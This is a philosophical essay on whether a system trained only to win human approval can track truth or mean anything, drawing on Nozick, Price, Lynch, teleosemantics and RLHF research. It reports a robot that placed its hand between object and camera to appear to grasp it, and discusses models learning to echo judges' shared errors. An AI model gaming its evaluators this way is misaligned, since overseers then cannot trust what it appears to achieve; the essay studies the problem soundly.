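# Can a system that models only human approval come to track truth?

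## The question and its three parts

An approval model is a system trained only to predict or obtain human approval, such as a like, a high rating, or a preference for one answer over another. Its training does not label any sentence as true or false. Philosophers, logicians and machine-learning researchers have each worked on parts of the question of whether such a system could still come to reason properly and follow the facts. The question matters in practice because developers tune chatbots partly on approval.

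Suppose a system has received only a long list of sentences and the ratings people gave them. It has no camera and no engineering library. Someone asks it whether the old bridge outside town is safe, and it outputs "Yes, the bridge is safe" because similar sentences have earned high ratings. A lorry driver who reads the answer could have three different doubts about it.

### Logic, content and tracking

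One doubt is whether the system's verdicts respect entailment. If it outputs "The bridge is safe" and "If the bridge is safe, lorries may cross", it ought to output "Lorries may cross", and it ought not to output "The bridge is unsafe" later. The alignment researcher Abram Demski has raised the concern that reasoning by association cannot distinguish "a implies b" from "a, and also b", because people who endorse one nearly always endorse the other.

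Another doubt, the content question, is whether any state of the system is about the world itself, as well as about how people receive sentences about the world. A truth condition is how the world has to be for a sentence, or an internal state, to be true. "The bridge is safe" is true just in case the bridge will carry the traffic that uses it, and a person can grasp this without knowing whether the bridge will. The score that the system assigns to a sentence plainly has a truth condition in one sense, because it is right or wrong as a prediction of what people will like. But that condition concerns people, so a score that correctly predicts that people will like "The bridge is safe" is accurate even if the bridge is unsafe.

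The driver's most pressing doubt concerns tracking: do the outputs follow the facts when approval does not?

A system could pass on one of these counts and fail on another. Suppose that all the judges (the people whose approval the system models) have read the same brochure from a bridge's builder, which falsely says that the bridge is safe. Their ratings are consistent with one another, so the system's outputs are too, and those outputs include every consequence of "the bridge is safe." The system passes on logic but fails on tracking. Suppose instead that the judges are careful inspectors who dislike long sentences. The system outputs each of "The north bridge is safe" and "The south bridge is safe" exactly when it is true, but never outputs the conjunction of the two, because the inspectors mark it down as clumsy. This system tracks the facts about each bridge but fails at an elementary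 inference.

Content and tracking can each occur without the other. If a driver believes that a bridge is safe because his cousin built it, his belief has a truth condition, but it would not change if the girders weakened. An alarm bell wired to a strain gauge may follow the state of the girders better than any inspector, yet few people would say the bell has a thought about them. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* similarly argues that the outputs of large language models are useful but mean nothing, because meaning depends on a speaker's intentions.

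*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between truthfulness and honesty. An AI system is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if what it says matches what it believes. The paper prefers truthfulness as a public standard partly because an evaluator can check a statement against the world without first deciding what it means for an AI system to believe something. For the same reason, one can test whether a system tracks truth without settling the content question. But tracking requires more than a run of true statements, since a system can be right by luck.

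### Nozick's conditions at the bridge

The philosopher Robert Nozick looked for what knowledge requires beyond true belief. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged text from his 1981 book, adds two conditions. Put in terms of outputs instead of beliefs, they come to this for the bridge:

- If the bridge were not safe, the system would not output "The bridge is safe".
- If the bridge were safe, the system would output "The bridge is safe".

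Nozick says that a true belief tracks the truth when it meets both conditions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on his book *Philosophical Explanations* stresses that both are subjunctive conditionals, not the material implications of elementary logic. A material implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so any system that happened to be right about a safe bridge would automatically meet the first condition. On the subjunctive reading, whether the system meets that condition depends on what it would output in situations close to the actual one in which the bridge is unsafe, and remote possibilities do not count against it.

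Suppose the bridge is safe and the system says so, but the judges judge the bridge by its paint. If a girder had cracked under fresh paint, they would have given the same ratings and the system would have given the same answer, so the first condition fails. The second condition can fail on its own. If the bridge had been just as sound but streaked with harmless rust, the judges would have rated "safe" lower and the system would not have given that answer, even though it was true.

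Nozick borrows a case in which a dictator dies, the newspapers report it, and then every outlet in the country falsely denies it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. His belief does not track the truth, because he would have believed the denials, as everyone else did, if he had seen them. Judges who happened not to hear a false rumour about the bridge are in the same position, and so is a system fitted to their ratings.

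Whether a system tracks truth also depends on its surroundings. In another of Nozick's examples, a man looks at a real barn in a district full of papier-mâché imitations. He does not know that it is a barn, because he would have taken a fake for one. If the only fakes were in another country, he might well know. Similarly, judges who inspect bridges by eye give a good signal where faults show on the surface and a poor one where they do not, even if the system that learns from them is the same. Tracking is therefore a property of the system together with its judges and their circumstances. When a system learns from ratings alone, a crack in a bridge can affect its output only if the crack changes what a judge notices, the judge changes a rating, and the new rating reaches the system, so a crack that opens after the last rating has no effect.

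Tracking serves here as a test of outputs and not as a full theory of knowledge, which philosophers still dispute.

### How developers model approval

Developers seldom ask for a verdict on a single sentence. More often they show a judge two answers to the same prompt and record which one the judge prefers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual model of such choices, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each answer has a hidden positive strength, and A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

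P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Let A be "The bridge is safe", with a score of 2.0, and B be "The bridge has a cracked girder", with a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a judge prefers A. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and no level above which an answer is good enough to assert. If both answers are false, one of them still wins the comparison. Lambert makes the same point about the data, in which the chosen answer is often better than the other but still not correct.

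The scores come from a reward model, a network that developers train on many such comparisons. Training adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each judge's choice. In the bridge example, whether or not the girder is cracked, this penalty is about 0.2 if the judge picked the reassuring sentence and about 1.7 if the judge picked the alarming one.

No term in the formula stands for truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the reward model approximates human preferences, not the true reward, which nobody observes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference data are not ground truth, unlike the labels in a mathematical dataset, because a judge may reward a confident wrong answer.

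The formula can produce scores that track truth. Lambert describes preference data for mathematics in which an automatic check labels the correct solution "preferred" and an incorrect one "rejected." With these data, the same formula and penalty produce a network that ranks correct solutions higher. What the scores come to represent depends on what decided the choices. When people decide, the scores reflect both truth and appeal, to the extent that each influenced them. Appeal here means anything other than truth that raises approval of a claim, such as confidence or flattery.

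The reward model only scores answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers start with a language model that can follow questions, fit a reward model to human comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. An early demonstration of learning from comparisons did not involve language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robotics tasks without letting them see the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice. Most of the tasks needed between thirty minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, although the researchers thought it unclear how to write a reward function for that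 behaviour by hand.

Those agents often did what the task required because the judges could see whether they had. When the judges could not see this, an agent could win approval without doing the task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that a robot meant to grasp an object instead held its manipulator between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues for the judges, without changing the learning rule.

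Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error in their model by assuming a ten per cent chance that a judge answers at random. This accounts for slips, but not for an error that most judges share, which will raise the answer's fitted score as if it were a merit.

### Christiano's approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano, lead author on those experiments, has also proposed approval as a deliberate design, though so far it has seemed a stand-in that developers use because they lack something better. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

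Christiano's reason was safety. Much of the concern about advanced AI was that a machine would pursue goals of its own, and that a small mistake in specifying a goal would give the machine a motive to conceal the mistake. He expected an approval-directed agent's failures to be less severe. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur does sloppy work, which Hugh will probably notice. Hugh's job as overseer is also smaller, because he has to judge an action rather than the entire future that a goal might bring about. Designers can also start with simple agents and strengthen agent and overseer together.

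Christiano himself stated that the proposal limits how well a system can track truth. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, whether or not they are. Its decisions can be no better than the weaker of the two, the player or Hugh, would allow. His remedy is to make the imagined Hugh much stronger than the real one, with hours to think, computers, assistants and hindsight. Such approval is far more considered than a contractor's judgment in three to five seconds, so a result about quick approval need not carry over to it.

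In one special case, a system loses nothing by predicting human approval instead of the truth. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. If the overseer thinks for at least as long as the agent and has at least as much evidence, predicting the overseer's opinion is as good a guide to the diamond's location as predicting the location directly. This condition is hard to meet, and more thinking time will not always be enough. Christiano concedes that actions selected for high ratings may distort the judgment of the person who looks at them.

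Even a fully informed overseer can rate actions badly. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a one per cent chance of collapsing and believes that his overseer, Hugh, knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to anything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh's ratings correctly identify the best action but ignore how much worse a collapse is than a needless stop. He can prevent the crossing by withholding high ratings from any crossing Arthur makes without knowing that the bridge is safe, or by penalizing a wrong crossing heavily and needless caution only slightly. At these odds, the penalty for needless caution must be very small. If a fatal crossing earns 0, a needless stop has to earn about 0.99 before stopping has the higher expected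 rating.

### The pure case and the mixed case

The system at the start of this section is the pure case, because all its evidence about the bridge comes from ratings. It has seen sentences only as candidates for approval, some true and some false, so a sentence's presence in its data is little evidence about the world. Christiano's Atari agents are close to this case in that they learned their goal from human comparisons alone, but they had richer evidence because they could observe the game.

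Language models are mixed in both respects. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Its developers started with GPT-3, which had already been trained on a large body of text. They fitted a reward model to human rankings of four to nine responses at a time, then tuned the language model against that reward. They also penalised the model for drifting from its earlier version during tuning, which limits how far approval can overwrite what it learned from the text. Many newer models go through a further stage that Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the training signal is a correctness reward based on checking the answer itself.

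A model can learn many facts from text alone. Lambert gives the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model with no approval training. It answers "George W. Bush" and then continues with stray facts about Florida and internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which was tuned with RLHF and other methods, gives the same name in two tidy sentences. Approval may have helped make the answer tidy, but the base model produced the name without it. Lambert thinks preference tuning works largely on style.

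This makes the evidence from language models lopsided. A chatbot that answers correctly about the bridge may be drawing on inspection reports in its training text, so its success is weak evidence that approval alone could have produced the correct answer. If accuracy falls when developers add approval tuning and change nothing else, that is better evidence of what approval does.

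## Whether speakers guided only by approval can assert or mean anything

Philosophers have imagined people who don't care about truth, to see how much of ordinary talk depends on caring about it. These people still have eyes, bodies and something to lose if they are wrong. An approval model has none of these, so if even those people could not assert anything, disagree or hold beliefs, the model presumably couldn't either.

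### Price's speakers without a norm of truth

In a 1998 paper, *Three Norms of Assertibility*, the Australian philosopher Huw Price set out three grounds on which speakers fault one another. For the bridge they come to this:

- You should not say that the bridge is safe if you do not believe it.
- You should not say it if your own evidence does not support it.
- You should not say it if the bridge is not safe, however sincere you are and however good your evidence.

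Price then imagines a community that has the norms of sincerity and justification but not the norm of truth. He calls what its members do "merely opinionated assertion". They have beliefs, at least in the sense that their words fit their actions, so a man who says the bridge is safe will drive over it. They also criticize each other for lying and for talking without evidence.

Suppose Anna has read the builder's brochure and says the bridge is safe. Ben has heard the girders creak and says it isn't. Both are sincere, and each has decent evidence. In Price's community, which has no norm of truth, neither has broken a rule, so they can note the difference and move on, as they would if she liked tea and he liked coffee. Under a norm of truth, each has to think the other said something they should not have said, and so has a reason to ask what the other has seen. Price thinks this is useful over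 time, because people who treat a difference of opinion as somebody's mistake end up pooling their evidence.

His speakers could still use the word "true". They could say "Everything the engineer told me is true" to endorse the engineer's claims without repeating them, and they could infer "It is true that the bridge is safe" from "The bridge is safe", and vice versa. Neither use requires anyone to think that a sincere, well-supported claim can still be wrong. So if an approval model outputs "It is true that the bridge is safe" whenever it outputs "The bridge is safe", that is no evidence that truth influences its outputs.

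Price argued against philosophers who see no practical difference between aiming at truth and aiming at justification, above all the American pragmatist Richard Rorty. Price (2026) recalls presenting the original version of a sequel, "Truth as Convenient Friction", at a workshop with Rorty in 1999. The two pragmatists agreed on much else, and Knowles (2026) revisits their dispute in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*.

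Part of Price's claim is about how people talk, and that part has some experimental support. *The distinctive “should” of assertability* reports two experiments in which participants read a brief story and judged whether someone should make a particular assertion. They also rated the assertion's truth, morality, rationality, etiquette, legality and folly. Of these ratings, truth best predicted whether they thought the person should make the assertion.

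If judges hold speakers to a norm of truth, they will mark down claims that they take to be false, and the ratings that an approval model learns from will contain traces of the norm. But a judge can mark down only what she *takes* to be false, and the norm applies to her too. If a girder has cracked, she was wrong to say that the bridge was safe, even if nobody ever finds out. A system with only her ratings can learn when she will object. It may also learn that people approve of the sentence "We could all be wrong about this", but that is only another fact about what people approve of.

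Two approval models trained on different judges would differ as Anna and Ben do in Price's community. If one were trained on people who have read the brochure and the other on people who have heard the girders, the first would output "The bridge is safe" and the second "The bridge is unsafe", and each would correctly predict its own judges. Neither model's training would give it a reason to change its output when given the other's. Only someone who wants to know whether the bridge is safe has a reason to think that one of them must be wrong.

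### Lynch's Facebookians

Price's speakers still care about evidence. In *Truth and the Facebookians* (2023), an essay on a Cardiff University blog, the philosopher Michael Lynch imagines speakers who don't. The Facebookians' one rule in politics is to say only what their friends like and what they are willing to defend against their enemies. Most of them don't know they follow this rule. They call their views true and talk about facts, but neither facts nor evidence ever influences them.

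Lynch draws three tentative conclusions. He suspects that the Facebookians do not make assertions, because an assertion is incorrect if it is false, and they do not respond to that kind of incorrectness. Their posts look more like encouragement. He also thinks that their disagreements are shallow. If one Facebookian commits to a claim and another to its negation, both can be correct by the standards that move them, as long as each pleases his own side. And he doubts that they have stable political beliefs, since beliefs ought to respond to evidence. What they call knowledge is a commitment that their peers applaud. He adds that they cannot accuse the powerful of saying something false if the powerful decide what everyone applauds.

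Lynch is right that a "like" is only a thumbs-up and cannot be true or false, but a claim that gets likes can be either, and a false rumour about a bridge is still false after ten thousand likes. To show that the Facebookians don't assert anything, Lynch needs the further premise that a speaker must be responsive to truth in order to assert, which some theories of assertion reject.

On one family of theories, to assert something is to commit oneself to its being so. *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro 2018) compares two such theories. The version associated with the nineteenth-century American philosopher C. S. Peirce treats asserting as accepting liability for the claim, while the version associated with Robert Brandom explains it by the norms of argument, such as the duty to defend a claim when challenged. Shapiro finds Brandom's version more defensible, and argues that neither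 has to start from a notion of what makes an assertion correct. By Brandom's standard the Facebookians do rather well, since their rule obliges them to be ready to defend what they post. An approval model might do as well in a thin sense. If judges rate whole conversations and dislike a speaker who drops a claim at the first challenge, training will produce a system that stands by its claims. It is less clear whether the system has thereby undertaken a commitment, because a commitment is usually something others can hold the speaker to, and a driver whose lorry goes into the river will hold the company that runs the system responsible.

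Lynch's doubt about belief depends on his stipulation that the Facebookians' commitments do not respond to evidence. But someone who says only what her friends like will respond to evidence indirectly if her friends respond to it. If her friends are bridge inspectors, a crack in a girder will change what they like, and so change what she says. Lynch's conclusion therefore applies to an approval model only if the judges do not respond to evidence, or if something prevents their evidence from affecting their ratings.

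The Facebookians also differ from a pure approval model in how their words can get meaning, because Lynch confines their rule to politics. Presumably they buy bread and cross bridges like everyone else, so words such as "bridge" and "safe" already have a meaning when they use them in political arguments. A pure approval model has no other activity through which its words could have acquired their meanings.

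### Truth as approval under better conditions

Both thought experiments assume that truth and approval are different things. Some pragmatists deny that the difference is deep. Peirce wrote in 1878 that "the truth" means the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end. Rorty did not believe in a fated end, but he thought that when we call a belief justified but perhaps not true, we are only warning that some better audience might reject it. He thought all we can do is try to justify our beliefs to ever wider audiences. If either of them is right, an approval model is modeling the right thing, but from a poor sample of it.

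Widening the audience does not always help, though. If the whole country has read the false brochure about the bridge, polling the country is no better than polling the town. One inspector with a torch would help more than a million extra readers, because the condition of the girder affects what she thinks. A defender of Rorty who calls the inspector a better audience has to explain why without saying that she is more likely to be right. He can appeal to the methods that people now respect, but people once respected astrologers, and a model of those people's approval would have learned to defer to astrologers.

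Peirce's account is more helpful here because he specified people who investigate. They drill into girders and load bridges until they bend. Their opinions converge because the bridge's behavior constrains them all alike, a constraint missing from a crowd that only exchanged likes. Peirce's ideal approval would therefore follow the truth because of what the investigators do before they approve. Christiano's approval-directed design uses a modest version of the same idea, an imagined overseer who has hours to think and assistants to help. The value of that overseer's approval likewise depends on whether anyone examines the bridge before the overseer judges it.

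Even ideal inquiry seems unable to establish some truths. Suppose someone demolished a bridge two centuries ago and melted down the iron, and no records survive. Either its third girder had a crack on a certain morning or it did not, but it is hard to believe that investigators would ever agree which. Peirce answered that we have no right to assume that a meaningful question would stay unsettled if inquiry went far enough. That may be good advice for inquirers, but it is strange to have to believe that inquiry would settle the question about the girder. Peirce's answer also doesn't help a system whose data stop at the ratings that people have already given.

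Idealised approval also faces a problem of motivation. If Anna, in Price's community, learned that investigators would one day reject her view of the bridge, she might ask why she should care. She believes what she says and has evidence for it, so she has broken no norm that she recognises. She will care only if she already treats the investigators' disagreement as a sign that she has made a mistake, and the norm of truth was supposed to supply that attitude. Truth might be definable as idealised approval, but that doesn't explain why a speaker who responds only to actual approval should defer to idealised approval.

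Matters of taste are the best case for approval. Whether liquorice is delicious seems to depend only on how people like it, and two people can differ about it without either being mistaken. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement, but they dispute how to describe it. Crispin Wright thinks that truth amounts to less in matters of taste than it does elsewhere, and that this gives him the better account of such disagreement. Price, in *Global Expressivism and Alethic Pluralism*, defends a single account of truth for all subjects, which explains truth by what speakers do when they call things true. Both views have much the same practical consequence for an approval model. Where liking settles the matter, the model can be right by predicting liking, because there is no other way to be right.

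Even so, the approval has to come from the right people. A model of one town's taste in food will mislead a visitor who doesn't share it. The judges are also rating sentences rather than the things the sentences describe, so someone who finds the bridge hideous will approve of "The bridge is hideous" while disapproving of the bridge. Nor do the ratings show which sentences are matters of taste and which are matters of fact. If half the judges reject "The bridge is pretty" and half reject "The bridge is safe", the two sentences get the same ratings. The system would need further evidence to discover that only the disagreement about safety calls for an inspection.

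### What a state was selected to reflect

What kind of speech act an approval-guided speaker performs is a separate question from whether anything inside a trained system could be about a bridge. Developers adjust millions of numbers in a network until it does well on some measure, rather than writing meanings into it. If the network's states are about anything, the explanation therefore probably lies in what those adjustments favoured.

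Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which, very roughly, a state means what it was selected to reflect. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, since revised) builds up to this view from simpler ideas. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. But every effect carries information about its causes, and few people would say that every effect represents its causes. To represent fire, a system must also use the information, as an animal does when it smells smoke and runs.

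That is still not enough, because a representation can be wrong. Smoke from a theatre machine isn't mistaken about there being a fire. Teleosemantics explains error using the biological notion of function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because they still exist as a result of past hearts helping animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. A heart that doesn't pump still has that function but fails to perform it. Certain cells in the visual cortex likewise have the function of detecting edges, because past cells of that kind helped animals by responding to edges. When an optical illusion activates these cells and no edge is there, they misrepresent. Learning can also establish functions, within a single lifetime.

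On this account, a state can be wrong most of the time and keep its meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention predator detectors, for which a hundred false alarms do less harm than one missed predator. Such a detector still represents predators. Abram Demski has defended teleosemantics in posts on the forum LessWrong. He says a map is about a territory because something optimised the map to match the territory, which leaves open how well the map matches.

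Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this to language models. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A state represents some feature of the world if it carries information about that feature, the system uses the information, and selection or learning gave the state the function of carrying it.
2. Language models get information about the world indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. Most human beings have never been near enriched uranium either, and they can still talk and think about it because they learned of it from others.
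3. Training is a form of selection. It strengthens internal states that help the model to succeed and weakens others.
4. If human judges prefer accurate answers, an answer succeeds partly because of how the world is, so this training favours some states because they carry information about the world.
5. Those states therefore have the function of reflecting the world, and when they cause an output, the output is meaningful too.

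Step 3 needs care because a language model's first stage of training only teaches it to predict the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the model's proximate function and accept that, on its own, it looks purely linguistic. They need the model to have an ultimate function that concerns the world. Their clearest example is a model that developers tune on pairs of answers, which judges rank *solely* by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. This tuning makes accurate answers more probable. They say a model that still makes things up can have states about the world, as long as tuning selected those states for carrying information about the world.

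The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that models were already impressive without tuning, so such a marginal procedure can hardly be the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is different from having content, since simple animals have states with content and a complicated system could produce impressive text without having any such states. Their reply seems right, though limited. They do not claim that a model understands what it outputs or has any conception of truth or falsity.

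Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues make a related argument about belief in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024). They grant for the sake of argument that models have states that represent the world, and ask whether any of these are beliefs. A state can represent something without being a belief, because the standard of correctness for belief is truth. If I imagine that I am the head chef at a French restaurant, my imagining isn't defective just because I am not. But if I *believe* it, my belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes me more confident in the kitchen.

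A model that has only learned to predict text does not seem to have any states that are supposed to be true. Its states are supposed to help it predict. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this holds even for a model that builds an internal picture of the world in order to predict better. A false but simpler picture might predict the text just as well, and it would then meet the standard that applies to it. But they add that RLHF can reward truthfulness, and internal states can then be selected for contributing to truthful answers. Truth becomes part of what those states are supposed to achieve, so they can be beliefs.

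They also draw a conclusion about logic. Text from the internet contradicts itself, so it would be odd to fault a model for contradicting itself if its only job is to match that text. The world contains no contradictions, so a system whose job is to describe the world accurately has a reason to be consistent. A pure approval model is like the text predictor, because if its judges contradict one another, an accurate model of their approval will contradict itself too.

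### Fly, or small dark moving thing

Both arguments start from training that rewards truthfulness, but one objection is that no training run has rewarded truthfulness itself. Developers can tell a judge to prefer the true answer, but the model is trained only on her choice. If training strengthened a state, it did so because the state helped win her approval. So a state that Coelho Mollo and Millière would read as "The bridge is safe" might instead mean "The judge will like the sentence 'The bridge is safe'". On that reading, the state is correct whenever the judge likes the sentence, even if the sentence is false, and the system isn't misrepresenting the bridge because it has no representation of the bridge.

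The objection remains even if the judges have only truth in mind, as in the example of answers ranked solely by accuracy, because the model still gets only their verdicts. Hofweber and colleagues concede something close to this when they note that one could say RLHF connects a model only to what the judge *believes* to be true. They add that people are in a similar predicament, since perception arguably connects us only to how things appear, and they leave the issue for later work.

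Philosophers discussed a version of this puzzle long before there were chatbots. A signal in a frog's visual system makes it snap at small dark things that move across its field of view. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all such things were flies, so the signal helped frogs to eat. But a frog will also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it. The signal is then false if it means "fly", but true if it means "small dark moving thing", in which case the frog was merely unlucky. Jerry Fodor used the case against teleosemantics. The frog's ancestors would have had the same meals and offspring on either reading, so their history does not seem to determine which one is correct.

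Teleosemanticists disagree about what the signal means. Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use it. Snapping and digesting helped the frog's ancestors only when what they caught was food, so on her view the signal means something like "frog food" and is false when a pellet triggers it. Karen Neander looks at what the visual system was selected to detect, and favours something closer to "small dark moving thing". Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about a state's exact content are misguided if we treat these theories as scientific theories meant to explain how cognitive systems work.

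Millikan's method gives the wrong result for approval, although it is usually the more hopeful one for anyone who wants a state to be about what matters in the world. The frog got no nourishment from a pellet, but the system got its full reward for a false sentence that the judges liked. The system benefited from the judges' approval, so Millikan's method seems to yield the content "this will please". Neander's method does no better, because an approval model responds to features of sentences.

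The teleosemanticist has a better reply. Natural selection ultimately favours every trait for its contribution to reproduction, but nobody concludes that every signal in a frog's brain means "this will help me to reproduce". A signal contributed to reproduction by indicating something in particular, and the theory assigns it that content. Similarly, training may favour every state of an approval model for its contribution to approval without every state being about approval. A state's content would be whatever it indicated that made using it win approval.

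Suppose a system models the approval of careful inspectors, who rate "No girder is cracked" and "The bolts are tight" highly for some bridges and not for others. The system forms an internal state from these ratings and uses it to predict how the inspectors will rate "Lorries may cross". This works because they approve of all three sentences when the bridge is sound and of none of them when it isn't. The best explanation of the state's success therefore includes the bridge's condition, which gives "The bridge is sound" some claim to be the state's content. If the judges have instead read the same brochure, a state of the same kind will succeed because the brochure praises all three features. The bridge's condition plays no part in that explanation, so it has no claim to be what the state is about.

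There is evidence that learning to predict can produce states of this sort. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet researchers found that its internal activations encoded which squares were the current player's, the opponent's or empty. When they altered the encoding of one square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière's explanation is that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network needs less computation if it represents the situation behind the descriptions. An approval model with thousands of ratings of sentences about one bridge might economize in the same way, but it would represent whatever produces the ratings. The rules and earlier moves determine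 an Othello board exactly, whereas people's ratings do not depend on the bridge in any such strict way.

Suppose that judges approved of a hundred sentences about bridges, ninety because they were true and ten because they were reassuring, though false. An internal state that followed the truth would correctly predict approval of ninety sentences. A state that followed what the judges find believable and pleasant would predict all hundred. If the system can form either state, training will tend to favour the one that follows the judges. If the judges had made no mistakes, the two states would have done equally well, and the training history would not settle which of the two things the system represents, as in the frog's case. Unlike the pure approval model, which learns only from ratings, a language model that has read inspection reports could find the truth easier to compute than the judges'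 weaknesses, and might follow the truth even though it would then predict only ninety ratings correctly.

The comparison with human perception therefore helps Hofweber and colleagues less than it might seem to. An animal that misperceives its surroundings walks into things, and if it misperceives them often, it starves. A model trained only on approval isn't penalized for agreeing with a mistaken judge, and when the mistake is common, the model gets more approval by sharing it. For such a model, "the judges take this to be so" fits its training history at least as well as "this is so", and fits better wherever the judges shared an error and rewarded it.

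Designers might supply the standard of truth that the training signal lacks. A clock that runs slow is still for telling the time, because someone made it for that. Hofweber and colleagues allow something similar when they discuss training text. Learning from text that happens to be true gives a model's states no new standard, but learning from text that someone chose *for* its truth arguably does. Developers who collect approval as a stand-in for truth could perhaps give a model the function of being truthful, even though their judges err. In the pure case, developers want only approval, so their intentions cannot give the model that function.

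Because these theories make content depend on history, they have a consequence that is hard to accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose numbers, by coincidence, exactly match those of a trained one. They hold that its states would have no content, because nothing selected them. By the same reasoning, two networks could have identical numbers and give identical answers, yet one could represent the bridge and the other the judges, because their developers had trained them for different things. Some philosophers will take this as a reason to doubt teleosemantics. If the theory is right, no test of a system's outputs could by itself settle what its states mean.

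### Meaning from the role of a word

Some theories of meaning give training much less importance. On a conceptual-role theory, a concept's meaning depends on how it relates to other concepts. Part of grasping "bachelor", for example, is being ready to infer "He is unmarried" from "He is a bachelor". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models plausibly capture much of this kind of meaning. They concluded that we can't determine what a model means from its training data or objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. If so, the fact that an approval model was rewarded only for approval is not evidence that its words lack meaning.

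The usual worry about this view comes from a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. They could look up any string of characters and find more strings, but they would never find out that one of them means "horse". Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the worry for most words but make an exception for logical ones. "And" does not stand for an object. Arguably, its whole meaning is that "A and B" follows from A together with B, and that each of A and B follows from "A and B", so a system that learned this pattern would have learned what "and" means as fully as anyone can.

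A pure approval model can use "and" with its usual meaning only to the extent that its judges' approvals follow the word's pattern of inference. The inspectors who disliked long sentences approved of "The north bridge is safe" and "The south bridge is safe" but not of the two joined by "and". A system that matched their ratings would accept each sentence and reject the combination, so its "and" would not have the usual meaning.

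Ratings can still teach a system that "The bridge is safe" and "People think that the bridge is safe" have different roles, because judges treat the two sentences differently. An inspector who has seen a crack in the bridge will reject the first but may accept "People think that the bridge is safe, but it isn't". A system that predicts her ratings has to treat the sentences differently too. A model of approval can therefore capture the difference between truth and popularity as a difference in how people use the words, which gives "safe" a different role from "popular". This difference in role does not connect either word to the actual bridge, and Harnad's dictionary lacked that kind of connection between words and things.

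### Reference borrowed from other speakers

Most people know about Aristotle only from what others have told them, and much of what they believe about him may be wrong, yet they still refer to him and not somebody else. Many philosophers of language explain this by the history of the name. Someone used it for the man, and later speakers picked it up from earlier ones. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that language models may be able to refer in the same way, because their training text comes from speakers whose words already refer to things. A model that picks up the name from that text may join the chain of speakers who have passed it on. Ants that happened to trace "Aristotle" in the sand would not, because they did not get the name from anyone who used it.

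Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that this leaves out the speaker's intentions. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and her listeners will naturally take her to mean that. Most people nonetheless judge that what she said was false, which makes sense only if her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant. Sita can also borrow a meaning from another speaker. If she overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker had in mind, she can report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, and her word means whatever the speaker's did. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people rarely use ambiguous words this way.

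They then generalise from ambiguous words to all words. A string of letters has no meaning by itself, and people could have given it any of countless others. Conventions narrow these down but differ from place to place. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada. Something must therefore determine which convention applies, and they hold that it is the speaker's intention. They argue that a language model has no such intentions, so its outputs have no literal meaning.

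The doubtful premise is that intentions are always necessary. In many conversations, other things seem to settle what is meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye notice this when they discuss "tall". Whether "Malik is quite tall" is true depends on whether Malik is being compared with other five-year-olds or with adults, and they say that nothing settles this for a language model's sentence *unless* the sentence is piggybacking on what a user has asked. But chatbots are nearly always answering somebody. When the lorry driver asks whether the old bridge outside town is safe, the question establishes that "bridge" has nothing to do with dentistry or cards. If the answer is "Yes, the bridge is safe", it is natural to hold that "bridge" keeps the meaning the driver gave it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a word keeps a user's meaning only if the speaker intends it to. That would be a reason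 to deny that the *system* means anything, but a weaker reason to deny that the sentence does.

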